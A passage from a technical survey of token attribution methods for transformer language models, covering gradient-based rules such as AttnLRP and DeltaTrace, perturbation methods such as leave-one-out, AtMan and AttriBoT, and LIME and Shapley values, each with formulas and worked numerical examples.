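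Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, so relevance flowed only through the values. This credits the words whose content the head copied but not the words that determined where it attended. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why both matter. A passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the model has to identify "the author of the play". The names provide the candidate answers, and the phrase determines which is correct. If the phrase works mainly by directing attention, a method with constant weights will give it too little credit.

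**Matrix products.** Gradient times input counts a product twice, as it did for the product of two words. AttnLRP gives each factor half, the same split that Integrated Gradients produced. For the attention output $O = AV$, where *A* holds the weights and *V* the values, the weight with which position *t* reads position *i* receives

$$R(A_{ti}) = \sum_c \frac{A_{ti} V_{ic}}{2\,O_{tc} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{tc}),$$

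where *c* runs over the dimensions of the output. The values receive the other half through the same formula, summed over *t* instead of *c*.

When a product has three factors, halving makes the scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. If a program computes $(ab)c$, *c* receives half of the relevance and *a* and *b* a quarter each. If it computes $a(bc)$, *a* receives half, although the result is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two models computing the same function get the same scores. The paper also questions how well relevance propagation approximates leave-one-out scores.

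**Softmax.** Passing relevance through unchanged would be wrong here because, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) points out, every output of a softmax depends on all of its inputs. AttnLRP applies gradient times input to the softmax alone. If $z_i$ is a query-key similarity and $s_i$ the resulting weight, the rule is

$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

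The subtracted term reflects that raising one weight lowers the others. With similarities of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first similarity receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0.

The remaining 0.76 goes to what Achtibat and colleagues call a bias term, which covers the constant part of the function and the error of the linear approximation. They acknowledge that this technically violates conservation. LRP's original convention restores the balance by treating the bias as an extra neuron, but relevance assigned to that neuron never reaches a token. The sum of AttnLRP's token scores can therefore differ considerably from the target score, so the scores lack the completeness that Integrated Gradients has.

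The split also depends on which similarity value counts as zero. Adding 1 to both similarities leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the rule now gives 0.36 and −0.12. AttnLRP needs no reference input, but rules of this kind measure contributions relative to an internal value of zero, which may not correspond to any text.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras et al., 2025) showed how to compute AttnLRP scores as gradient times input, without a separate backward program, by changing only the derivatives of the non-linear operations. The modified backward pass halves the gradient at each product, treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant, and replaces the slope $g'(z)$ of an activation function with the ratio $g(z)/z$. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, outputs about −0.28 at *z* = −1.28, but its slope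 there is zero. An ordinary gradient stops at that neuron, whereas the ratio of 0.22 lets the relevance through.

The documentation for LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, recommends this version because it is faster and easier to use. The final step multiplies each embedding by its modified gradient and sums over the dimensions. According to the documentation, the method needs about one backward pass regardless of the model's depth, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers.

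Relevance propagation takes more work to adapt to a new model, because each new type of layer needs a rule before relevance can pass through it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes this easier by attaching rules to the elementary operations that automatic differentiation software already records, instead of to each architecture's layers, but someone still has to choose the rules.

### Grad-ELLM

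Grad-ELLM passes gradients back only as far as the attention layers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapted it from a method for models that match images with captions. The target score is the logit $\ell_t$ of the next token. At the position that predicts this token, the attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Each dimension of $o$ is called a channel.

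The method needs two sets of weights. The gradient supplies one for each channel, $w_c = \partial \ell_t / \partial o_c$, which measures how strongly that channel affects the logit. The similarity between the current query and each token's key supplies one for each token, $\lambda_i$. In each layer, token *i* then scores

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big).$$

The maximum discards negative scores, so the method cannot identify words that count against the output. The last step combines the scores from several layers.

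The formula would be gradient times input, applied to the head's output, if $\lambda_i$ were the model's real attention weight. But Huang and Chan do not use the softmax. They rescale the similarities linearly so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, because softmax concentrates nearly all the weight on a few tokens and produces sparse heat maps. An invented example shows how much this can change:

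| Token | Similarity | Softmax weight | Rescaled weight | Gradient · value | Score with softmax | Grad-ELLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

Token A has the highest score with the model's own weights, but token B has the highest after rescaling. Token C's score falls to zero because the rescaling always gives one token a weight of zero. Huang and Chan defend the rescaling by arguing that tokens similar to the attended one probably contain similar information. That may be true, but the rescaling can credit a token for information that the model took from another token.

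Their derivation makes two further simplifications. It treats the final logit as a sum of separate contributions from each layer's attention output, and it omits the feed-forward network that follows attention in a transformer, so that a layer's output is its input plus the attention output. The method also credits the value vector at position *i* to token *i*. This is accurate in the first layer, but in later layers that vector already contains information from earlier tokens.

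The number of layers to aggregate must also be chosen. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and for each model and dataset used the number that did best on their faithfulness metrics. Someone who wants to explain a single answer would have to run a similar search first or guess. But the method is fast. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 0.32 seconds per review, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input and 6.45 for Integrated Gradients with 16 steps.

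### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace starts from a difference that it measures by running the model twice, and then divides that difference among the tokens. Liang and colleagues take a prompt and a finished response *y*, and define the target score as the log-probability of the response, $F(x; y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. One run scores the response after the original prompt, $x_1$. The other scores it after a reference prompt, $x_0$, in which an end-of-sequence token (EOS) replaces every token that the analyst wants to explain. The quantity to divide is

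$$\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y).$$

Both runs use the same response, so the model does not generate anything new. Because the embeddings of the response tokens do not change, these tokens receive scores of exactly zero, and the generated prefix cannot absorb credit as it did in Nguyen's experiment.

Ordinary derivatives cannot reconstruct a difference of this size, because they describe only what happens near the original input. DeltaTrace replaces them with secant slopes, which connect the values from the two runs. For an activation function with input *a* and output *h*, the slope is

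$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Multiplying this slope by the change in the input gives the exact change in the output. If the input is the same in both runs, the method uses the ordinary derivative instead.

A product needs more care, since both factors can change at once. Suppose that masking the prompt changes an attention weight *P* from 0.8 to 0.2 and the corresponding value *V* from 3 to 1, so that their product differs by 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. The derivatives at the original input would assign 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the value and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the weight, which together make 3.4. DeltaTrace uses the average of the two runs instead:

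$$\Delta (PV) = \bar{P}\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar{V}.$$

The value then gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the weight gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which add up to 2.2. Averaging gives each factor half of the part of the change that occurs only when both factors change.

For a softmax, ordinary backpropagation computes the slope at each input as $p_i (m_i - \bar{m})$, where $m_i$ is the slope arriving at probability $p_i$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average of these slopes, weighted by the probabilities. DeltaTrace keeps this form but replaces each probability, including in the average, with the logarithmic mean of its two values, $p_i$ from the original run and $q_i$ from the masked one:

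$$\ell_i = \frac{p_i - q_i}{\ln (p_i / q_i)}.$$

The same construction handles the softmax over the vocabulary, which shows the effect of saturation clearly. For example, a model with only two label words might give "Negative" a logit of 4 and "Positive" a logit of 1 in the original run, and give both a logit of 1 in the masked run. The log-probability of "Negative" is then 0.64 lower in the masked run. The secant rule gives this full difference, while the derivative at the original input predicts only 0.14 because the curve is nearly flat at a probability of 0.95.

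The backward pass combines all these local slopes into one slope $m_{e_i}$ for each token's embedding. A token's score is the product of this slope and the change in its embedding, summed over the dimensions:

$$A_i = m_{e_i} \cdot (e_{i,1} - e_{i,0}), \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F.$$

The scores add up because every rule divides an operation's change among its inputs without gain or loss. Their sum does not depend on a step count, as it does in Integrated Gradients, and only rounding can change it. Scores can be positive or negative, and an analyst can add them up over a sentence or a passage. Because *F* uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the probability of the whole response.

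DeltaTrace is closely related to AttnLRP. For any function with $g(0) = 0$, AttnLRP's ratio $g(z)/z$ is the secant slope between zero and the actual activation. Averaging gives AttnLRP's half-and-half rule when both factors are zero in the reference run. For these operations, DeltaTrace replaces the artificial zero with values the model computes on another prompt. Like AttnLRP, it splits a product of three factors differently depending on the order in which the program multiplies them.

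The method requires two forward runs and one backward pass with custom rules. Liang and colleagues needed 11.4 seconds in total for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B. Attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, but the extra memory grows only linearly because the software processes attention in small blocks. They also derived rules for Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that replaces attention with a running memory. For these layers, they calculate the split both ways, exchanging the roles of the two runs, and average the results. They list no rule for expert routing, although a secant slope could in principle span the jumps that make Integrated Gradients fail.

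An exact total does not make the individual scores correct. The equal split is a convention, and other conventions would give different scores with the same sum. The total also depends on using the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as the mask. A long run of EOS tokens is an unusual input, so part of $\Delta F$ may reflect how the model reacts to the mask rather than the loss of information. The reference also masks all the tokens together. If two sentences state the same fact, masking both may lower the response's probability sharply, and the sentences will share the credit even if deleting either one alone would change almost nothing.

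### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes uses unmodified derivatives and lets the user choose what to differentiate. Let *y* be the final vector from which the model computes the logits, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of *y* with respect to the embedding of token *t*. Liu and colleagues pick a direction *v* and define the token's influence as $\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$, the largest shift along *v* that a small change of fixed size in the embedding can cause.

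Semantic Scope sets *v* to the output matrix row for a chosen word, so that $v^\top y$ is the word's logit. This gives the same saliency score as in the previous section. Fisher Scope instead measures influence on the whole probability distribution, which is useful in tasks such as translation, where many next words may be acceptable. The change in the distribution can be measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after a change to the input. Because this divergence is at its minimum at the original input, its gradient there is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature to find the direction in which a shift of *y* changes the distribution most, and set *v* to that direction.

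Temperature Scope measures influence on the model's confidence. It takes the derivative of the length of the vector *y*, because a longer *y* scales up all the logits and makes the distribution more sharply peaked. The method treats the pattern of the logits as fixed and attributes only their overall scale.

Each scope needs one backward pass per prediction. The scores have no sign, so a word that raises the target logit and one that lowers it can get the same score. The scores also reflect only the effect of very small changes to an embedding, which makes them vulnerable to saturation. Fisher Scope discards every direction except the most sensitive one.

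### HETA

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) adds second derivatives, on the reasoning that a gradient can be zero where a larger change would still have an effect. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, define the score of token *i* as

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

The factor $M_i$ estimates how much information attention carries from token *i* to the predicted position across all layers, accounting for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token *i* masked. The analyst chooses the weights β and γ.

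The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, would have about 10 billion entries for a prompt of 100 tokens in Qwen3-0.6B. Instead of computing the whole matrix, Pramanik and colleagues compute its products with random vectors, which requires only extra backward passes. Their formula keeps only the parts of the matrix that concern a single token, so it can detect curvature within an embedding but not interactions between tokens, even though they present the method as capturing interactions. For example, both curvature scores are zero for the function $x_1 x_2$, where each variable represents one word.

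Curvature does not always help with saturation either. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function $\log(1 + e^z)$ at very negative *z*, where the gradient almost vanishes, but the second derivative almost vanishes there too. At *z* = −10, both are about 0.00005. The masking term, an inference-based score within this gradient-based method, can still detect an effect in such cases, but it needs an additional run for every token. HETA's components are all non-negative, so its scores cannot distinguish tokens that support an output from tokens that oppose it.

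### Attention Bias Optimization

Attention Bias Optimization trains a score for each token instead of deriving it from the model's gradient at the original input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, began with a prompt that gave conflicting passwords. Adding a constant to the query-key similarities of one statement raised the probability of its password from about 14% to about 40%. They reasoned that if more attention to a token makes an output more likely, the token is important for that output.

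The method gives each input token *i* one adjustable number, $\alpha_i$, and adds it to the token's similarities in every head and layer before the softmax. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser searches for the values that minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $p_\alpha$ is the probability of the target token with the biases in place and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the target more probable, and the second is meant to keep the biases small and reserve high values for a few tokens. The learned biases are the attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but found that these made training unstable without improving the scores.

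This approach requires modifying attention inside the model and running a new optimisation for every explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the computation this requires and the variation in results between runs. They attribute the variation to the irregular shape of the function being minimised, but the penalty may also contribute. The sigmoid is smallest for very negative biases rather than at zero, and lowering all the biases by the same amount leaves every attention weight unchanged. The optimiser can therefore always reduce the penalty without affecting the prediction, so the function has no minimum and the final biases depend on when optimisation stops. Differences between tokens' biases should be more meaningful than the values themselves.

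The method also assumes that the tokens that can raise an output's probability are the ones that produced it. In the password experiment, extra attention made the model favour a statement that it would not otherwise have favoured. A token can therefore have a high bias because attending to it more would support the target, even if the model did not rely on it in the original run.

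## Removing or replacing one part of the input at a time

The simplest inference-based attribution score is how much the target score falls when the analyst removes one part of the input and reruns the model. This is the leave-one-out score, and some papers call the method feature ablation or occlusion.

Take the prompt "Review: Horrific movie, don't see it. Answer:", with the logit of "Negative" minus the logit of "Positive" as the target score. Suppose that the original run gives logits of 4 and 1, so the target score is 3. The analyst deletes "Horrific", runs the model on "Review: movie, don't see it. Answer:" and gets logits of 2.4 and 2. The target score is now 0.4, so "Horrific" scores 2.6. Other deletions might give these results (all the numbers are invented):

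| Deleted part | Remaining review | Target score | Leave-one-out score | Fall in probability of "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Horrific movie, don't see it. | 3.0 | | |
| Horrific | movie, don't see it. | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| don't | Horrific movie, see it. | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| see | Horrific movie, don't it. | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| it | Horrific movie, don't see. | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| don't see it | Horrific movie. | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

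"Don't" scores almost as high as "Horrific" because deleting "Don't" turns a warning into a recommendation. Deleting the whole phrase "don't see it" only removes the warning, so the phrase scores 0.5 even though its three words' scores add up to 2.2. Leave-one-out scores lack completeness, and two important parts that repeat the same information can both score close to zero.

### Choosing the unit

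An input of *n* parts takes *n* + 1 runs, so the amount of computation depends largely on the size of the parts. *AttriBoT* (Fengyuan Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Its average example has 1,249 tokens in about 41 sentences and 10 paragraphs. Scoring an example of that length takes about 1,250 runs by token, 42 by sentence or 11 by paragraph.

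Smaller units do not always give a more precise explanation. Miglani and colleagues point out that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Deleting "sp" leaves a different word, so its score measures the effect of replacing "spending" with "ending". Scoring a whole sentence avoids this problem but can't show which word mattered. A sentence score may be enough for someone who only wants to know which retrieved document to check.

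A unit can also combine words from different parts of the input. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Replacing only the city with Seattle would put Seattle in Florida, so they suggest changing strongly related parts, such as the city and state, together, and the pair then gets a single score.

### Choosing what to put in its place

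Deletion is only one perturbation operator. The main alternatives differ in what the model receives and in how much access the analyst needs:

| Operator | What replaces "Horrific" | Access needed | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing, and later words move forward | text only | can break the grammar |
| Mask or padding token | a placeholder | token input | many models never learned to read it as missing text |
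| Zeroed embedding | a vector of zeros | embeddings | matches no token |
| Plausible replacement | another word, such as "Long" | text only | the score depends on the word chosen |
| Bounded noise | the word's own embedding plus a small random vector | embeddings | much of the meaning may survive |

Each way of removing or replacing part of the input makes a different comparison, so the attribution scores can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, replacing "Horrific" with "Superb" should change the target score more than replacing it with "Long". The choice of removal or replacement can also change which attribution method scores highest on a test of faithfulness.

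Replacing a token with a very similar one measures sensitivity to small changes in wording. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Because a model's answers vary by chance, they sample many answers to the original and altered prompts and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance alone would explain. In one example, the answers to a request for legal advice depended on a person's name that should have been irrelevant. The method suits audits for this kind of dependence, but it could give "Horrific" a low score if its nearest neighbours are words like "horrible", which support the same label.

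### When the altered prompt is unlike ordinary text

An altered prompt may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the analyst deletes "Palm" from the prompt about Dave, the prompt places Dave in "Coast, FL", which is not a normal name for a Florida city. The probability of the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" may then fall either because the model has lost information about where Dave lives or because the strange name has disturbed its predictions.

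A third prompt can help to separate these effects. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the odd prompt and $x^*$ a natural one without the original information, such as "Dave lives in Ocala, FL". Then

$$F(x) - F(\tilde{x}) = \big[F(x) - F(x^*)\big] + \big[F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x})\big].$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the city, and the second measures the additional effect of the odd text. Suppose the log-probability of the continuation falls by 1.2 with "Coast" and by 0.3 with "Ocala". The change of city then accounts for 0.3 of the 1.2 fall, and the odd name accounts for the other 0.9. This split depends on the comparison city, because another city might be more or less associated with golf, which would change both brackets. Miglani and colleagues' software can therefore draw replacements from a list or a distribution instead of using a single one.

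Another option is to train the model to handle missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling-8B, the model that fills in masked positions, was trained. In training, a mask token replaces each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". A prompt with one masked word is therefore familiar input. But the model also learns to guess masked words from their context, so a word's score depends on how much the word adds to that context. If "Coast, FL" is enough to suggest "Palm", masking "Palm" may have little effect.

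The next four methods work with existing models that were trained without masks. ReAGent needs only the model's probabilities and a second language model. Value Zeroing, AtMan and Noiser also compare runs, but they alter embeddings or attention inside the model.

### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in gaps in sentences. Their method changes several tokens at once and relies on repetition to separate their effects. Each step replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures the fall in the probability of the next token, $\Delta p$. The method then updates a running score for every token:

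$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \ln\frac{1 + \delta_i}{1 - \delta_i}, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} \Delta p & \text{if token } i \text{ was replaced} \\ -\Delta p & \text{if it was kept.} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.5. The running score of every replaced token rises by 1.10, and that of every other token falls by 1.10. An irrelevant token's score also rises when it is replaced in the same step as an important one, but over many random draws the important token's score should rise more often. The final scores are a softmax of the running scores, so they are all positive and do not show which tokens opposed the prediction.

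To check whether the search can stop, the method replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens. The search ends if the original next token is still among the model's three most likely predictions, since the remaining 30% then evidently contain enough information. Zhao and Shan average the results of three such searches. Across six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the average search took between 108 and 364 steps. Each generated token to be explained requires a new set of searches.

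Their comparison with other replacements only partly supports the idea that natural text produces better scores. It shows that RoBERTa's replacements make the search much faster, but not that they make the scores more faithful. With random words from the vocabulary, the search took about 9 to 35 times as many steps. But the resulting scores were better for all six models on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when highly scored tokens lose information. They were also better for four of the six on sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction survives when mainly those tokens remain. The extra steps may explain this, since they give the method more measurements to average.

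### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing removes a token's contribution inside an attention layer without changing the input. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that deleting an input token changes too much, because it also changes the other tokens' queries and keys and the attention weights. Their method sets the token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and keeps all the queries and keys.

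Suppose that a position attends to three tokens with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first token is removed, the softmax rescales the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. Value Zeroing keeps them at 0.3 and 0.1, so the head's output loses only the first token's contribution. The rest of the layer then runs as usual, and the score is the cosine distance between the position's new and original output vectors.

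This score measures how much one token affects another token's vector in a single layer. It has no sign and no target score, so it can't show whether "Horrific" supported "Negative" or "Positive". Mohebbi and colleagues multiply the layers' score matrices together, a technique called attention rollout, to get one score per input token.

Value Zeroing was tested on BERT-type models with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". The combined scores had a rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word of 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version fine-tuned on the task. These were the highest correlations of any method compared, but they are low enough that Value Zeroing is a poor substitute for leave-one-out scores. It also may not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the remaining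 weights in the example add up to only 0.4, whereas attention weights in an ordinary run always add up to 1.

### AtMan

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens the attention that a token receives. It multiplies all the query-key similarities for that token by $1 - f$, in every head and layer, before the softmax. *f* is 0.9, so each similarity falls to a tenth of its value. The token's score is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the target tokens.

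In an example from Deiseroth and colleagues, a model completes "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". With no tokens suppressed, the cross-entropy is 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing each input token in turn gives "burgers" the highest score, 14.2. Like leave-one-out, the method needs one altered run per token, but the runs are independent and can be done in parallel. Deiseroth and colleagues emphasise that the method saves memory, because backpropagation needs almost twice as much as a forward run. For inputs with repeated information, such as neighbouring image patches, they suppress similar tokens together.

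The multiplication does not always suppress a token, however. It moves the similarity towards zero, so a negative similarity rises and the softmax gives the token more attention. If two tokens have similarities of 2 and −3, the second gets 0.7% of the attention. Multiplying its similarity by 0.1 gives −0.3, which raises its share to 9%. The effect of this extra attention contributes to the token's score. Deiseroth and colleagues report that mild suppression worked better than masking a token completely, but subtracting a constant from the token's similarities would also be mild and would always lower its share.

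### Noiser

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, try to keep the altered input familiar by limiting the size of the change. They draw a random noise vector **n** and add a multiple of it, *k***n**, to one token's embedding. A binary search finds the largest *k* at which the model's most likely next token stays the same. After repeating the search for every token, they take the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$, and use it for all of them:

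$$a_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ with } k_{\min}\mathbf{n} \text{ added to token } i).$$

Because every token receives the same noise, a larger fall in probability indicates greater sensitivity. Giving each token its own noise limit worked less well. On short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the average faithfulness score fell from 1.81 to 1.17, where zero means no better than random. This is probably because individual limits bring every token close to the point where the prediction changes, which makes the tokens harder to tell apart.

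The bound does not fully serve its purpose, because an unchanged prediction does not show that the input is familiar, and the noisy embedding still matches no word. The method is also closer to measuring a gradient than the effect of removing a word, since small amounts of noise can leave the prediction unchanged even when the word is essential. The search takes ten runs per token, compared with one for plain leave-one-out.

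Noiser scored 1.81 for faithfulness on the factual prompts, far above occlusion's 0.46. But the faithfulness measure randomly blanks parts of the embeddings, which resembles the noise that Noiser adds and may favour it. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave another language model the half of each prompt's words that a method had scored highest, and asked it to complete the sentence. It succeeded for 51% of prompts with the words that occlusion selected and for 45% with Noiser's. This test does not measure faithfulness, because the second model may use the words differently from the first, but it gives no reason to prefer Noiser, which needs more computation.

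### Making leave-one-out affordable with AttriBoT

AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and combines several ways to reduce the computation it requires. Liu and colleagues measure the log-probability of an answer that a large model has already written, with and without each sentence or paragraph of the context, so the model generates no new text. Their main target is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

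Caching avoids repeated work because the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that position. When the analyst deletes the third sentence, the software can reuse the keys and values of the first two. With four sentences of equal length, plain leave-one-out processes three sentences in each of four altered runs, or 12 in total. With caching, it processes only the sentences after each gap, or 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 in total. The saving approaches a factor of two in theory and was about 1.6 in practice. The scores are the same as those computed without caching, apart from rounding.

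Hierarchical search scores whole paragraphs first, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then scores their sentences. For ten paragraphs of four sentences each, plain leave-one-out makes 40 altered runs on 39 sentences each, for a total of 1,560 sentences. Scoring the paragraphs takes ten runs on 36 sentences each. If the analyst keeps two paragraphs, scoring their sentences takes eight runs on seven sentences each. The hierarchical total is 416 sentences, about a quarter as many as leave-one-out.

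The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. That assumption fails badly for "don't see it" in the film review, but full sentences in an encyclopedia depend on each other less than words in a phrase do. On HotpotQA, the correlation between paragraph scores and the sums of their sentences' scores was 0.97. The final scores measure each sentence's effect in the shortened context rather than in the original one.

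Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with a smaller one from the same family, called a proxy, saves the most computation. The proxy only re-scores the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, the proxy's sentence scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 when the proxy had 8 billion parameters and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. Proxies from other families, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat less accurate. A more cautious version uses the proxy only to select candidate sentences, which the large model then scores. When the 8-billion-parameter proxy selected ten sentences, they included 85% of the sentences that had unusually high scores in the large model.

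Together, these techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Generating an answer on HotpotQA took an average of 18 GPU-seconds, so attribution would take about 0.6. Liu and colleagues also advise removing duplicate passages before computing scores.

Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up with AttriBoT lowers mean average precision, which measures how close the important sentences come to the top of the ranking, by only 10%. But human annotators decided which sentences were important in this comparison, so the figure measures plausibility, not how well AttriBoT reproduces the large model's own leave-one-out scores. The approximations preserved agreement with the annotators better than agreement with the large model, so the loss of faithfulness is probably greater than 10%.

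The accuracy may also depend on the task. All three of their datasets consist of questions about a supplied text, where a few passages usually contain the answer and the search can safely discard the rest. A long review whose rating depends on many mildly critical sentences would be harder, because the search could discard most of the evidence before scoring it.

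## Shapley values and linear surrogates fitted to many perturbed inputs

Leave-one-out scores can mislead when the effect of one part depends on another. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), "fails" counts as praise only because "never" comes before it. Suppose that a model gives the following target scores, the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative", when the analyst deletes one or both words (the numbers are invented):

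| Words kept | Sentence | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Her acting to impress | 1 |
| never | Her acting never to impress | 0 |
| fails | Her acting fails to impress | −3 |
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

The leave-one-out scores are 6 for "never" and 3 for "fails". Both words look like praise, although adding "fails" without "never" lowers the target score by 4. The two scores add up to 9, but the words together raise the target score by only 2. Leave-one-out can also miss redundant parts.

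Removing random subsets of the input helps with both problems. If each part has a 50% chance of staying in, any two parts are both missing from about a quarter of the runs, so the analyst sees what happens without either of them. To turn the results into one score per part, the analyst can fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the target score from the list of parts present, or average each part's effect over many subsets.

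### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For a text of *n* different words, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random number of words to keep, then choose at random which ones. Record the choice as a vector *z* of *n* ones and zeros.
2. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability *f*(*z*) of the class.
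3. Weight the run by its closeness to the original text, $\pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$. *D* is a distance, such as the cosine distance between *z* and a vector of ones, and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Repeat *N* times. Then select *K* words with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
5. Fit a linear function of those *K* words by minimising the weighted squared error, $\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\big)^2$. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution scores.

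The weights make the explanation local, meaning that the linear function has to be accurate mainly for texts close to the original. With σ = 0.25, a run that keeps 81 of 100 words has a distance of 0.1 and a weight of 0.85, while a run that keeps 25 has a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism and was right for 94% of held-out posts. In one post, LIME gave high scores to words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a correlation peculiar to this dataset, which could not be seen from its held-out accuracy.

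Explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Running a large language model 5,000 times would take far longer, so most later work tries to reduce the number of runs.

### The Shapley value

LIME's scores depend on σ and on the distance function, which the analyst chooses by judgement. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, instead follows from a list of requirements. Here the players are the parts of the input, and the payoff *F*(*S*) is the target score when only the parts in the set *S* are present. The score of part *i* is

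$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* parts and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The bracket is the change in the target score when part *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering. A Shapley value is therefore a part's average effect when the parts enter an empty input one by one in random order.

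Two words can be added in only two orders. If "never" is added first, it lowers the target score from 1 to 0, and "fails" then raises it from 0 to 3. If "fails" is added first, it lowers the score from 1 to −3, and "never" then raises it from −3 to 3. The average change is 2.5 for "never" and −0.5 for "fails".

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** This is another name for completeness, with the empty input as the reference. In the example, 2.5 − 0.5 equals 3 − 1.
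- **Symmetry.** Two parts that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A part that never changes the target score gets zero.
- **Linearity.** This is the same requirement as for Integrated Gradients. The attributions for a difference between two logits, for example, are the differences between the attributions for each logit.

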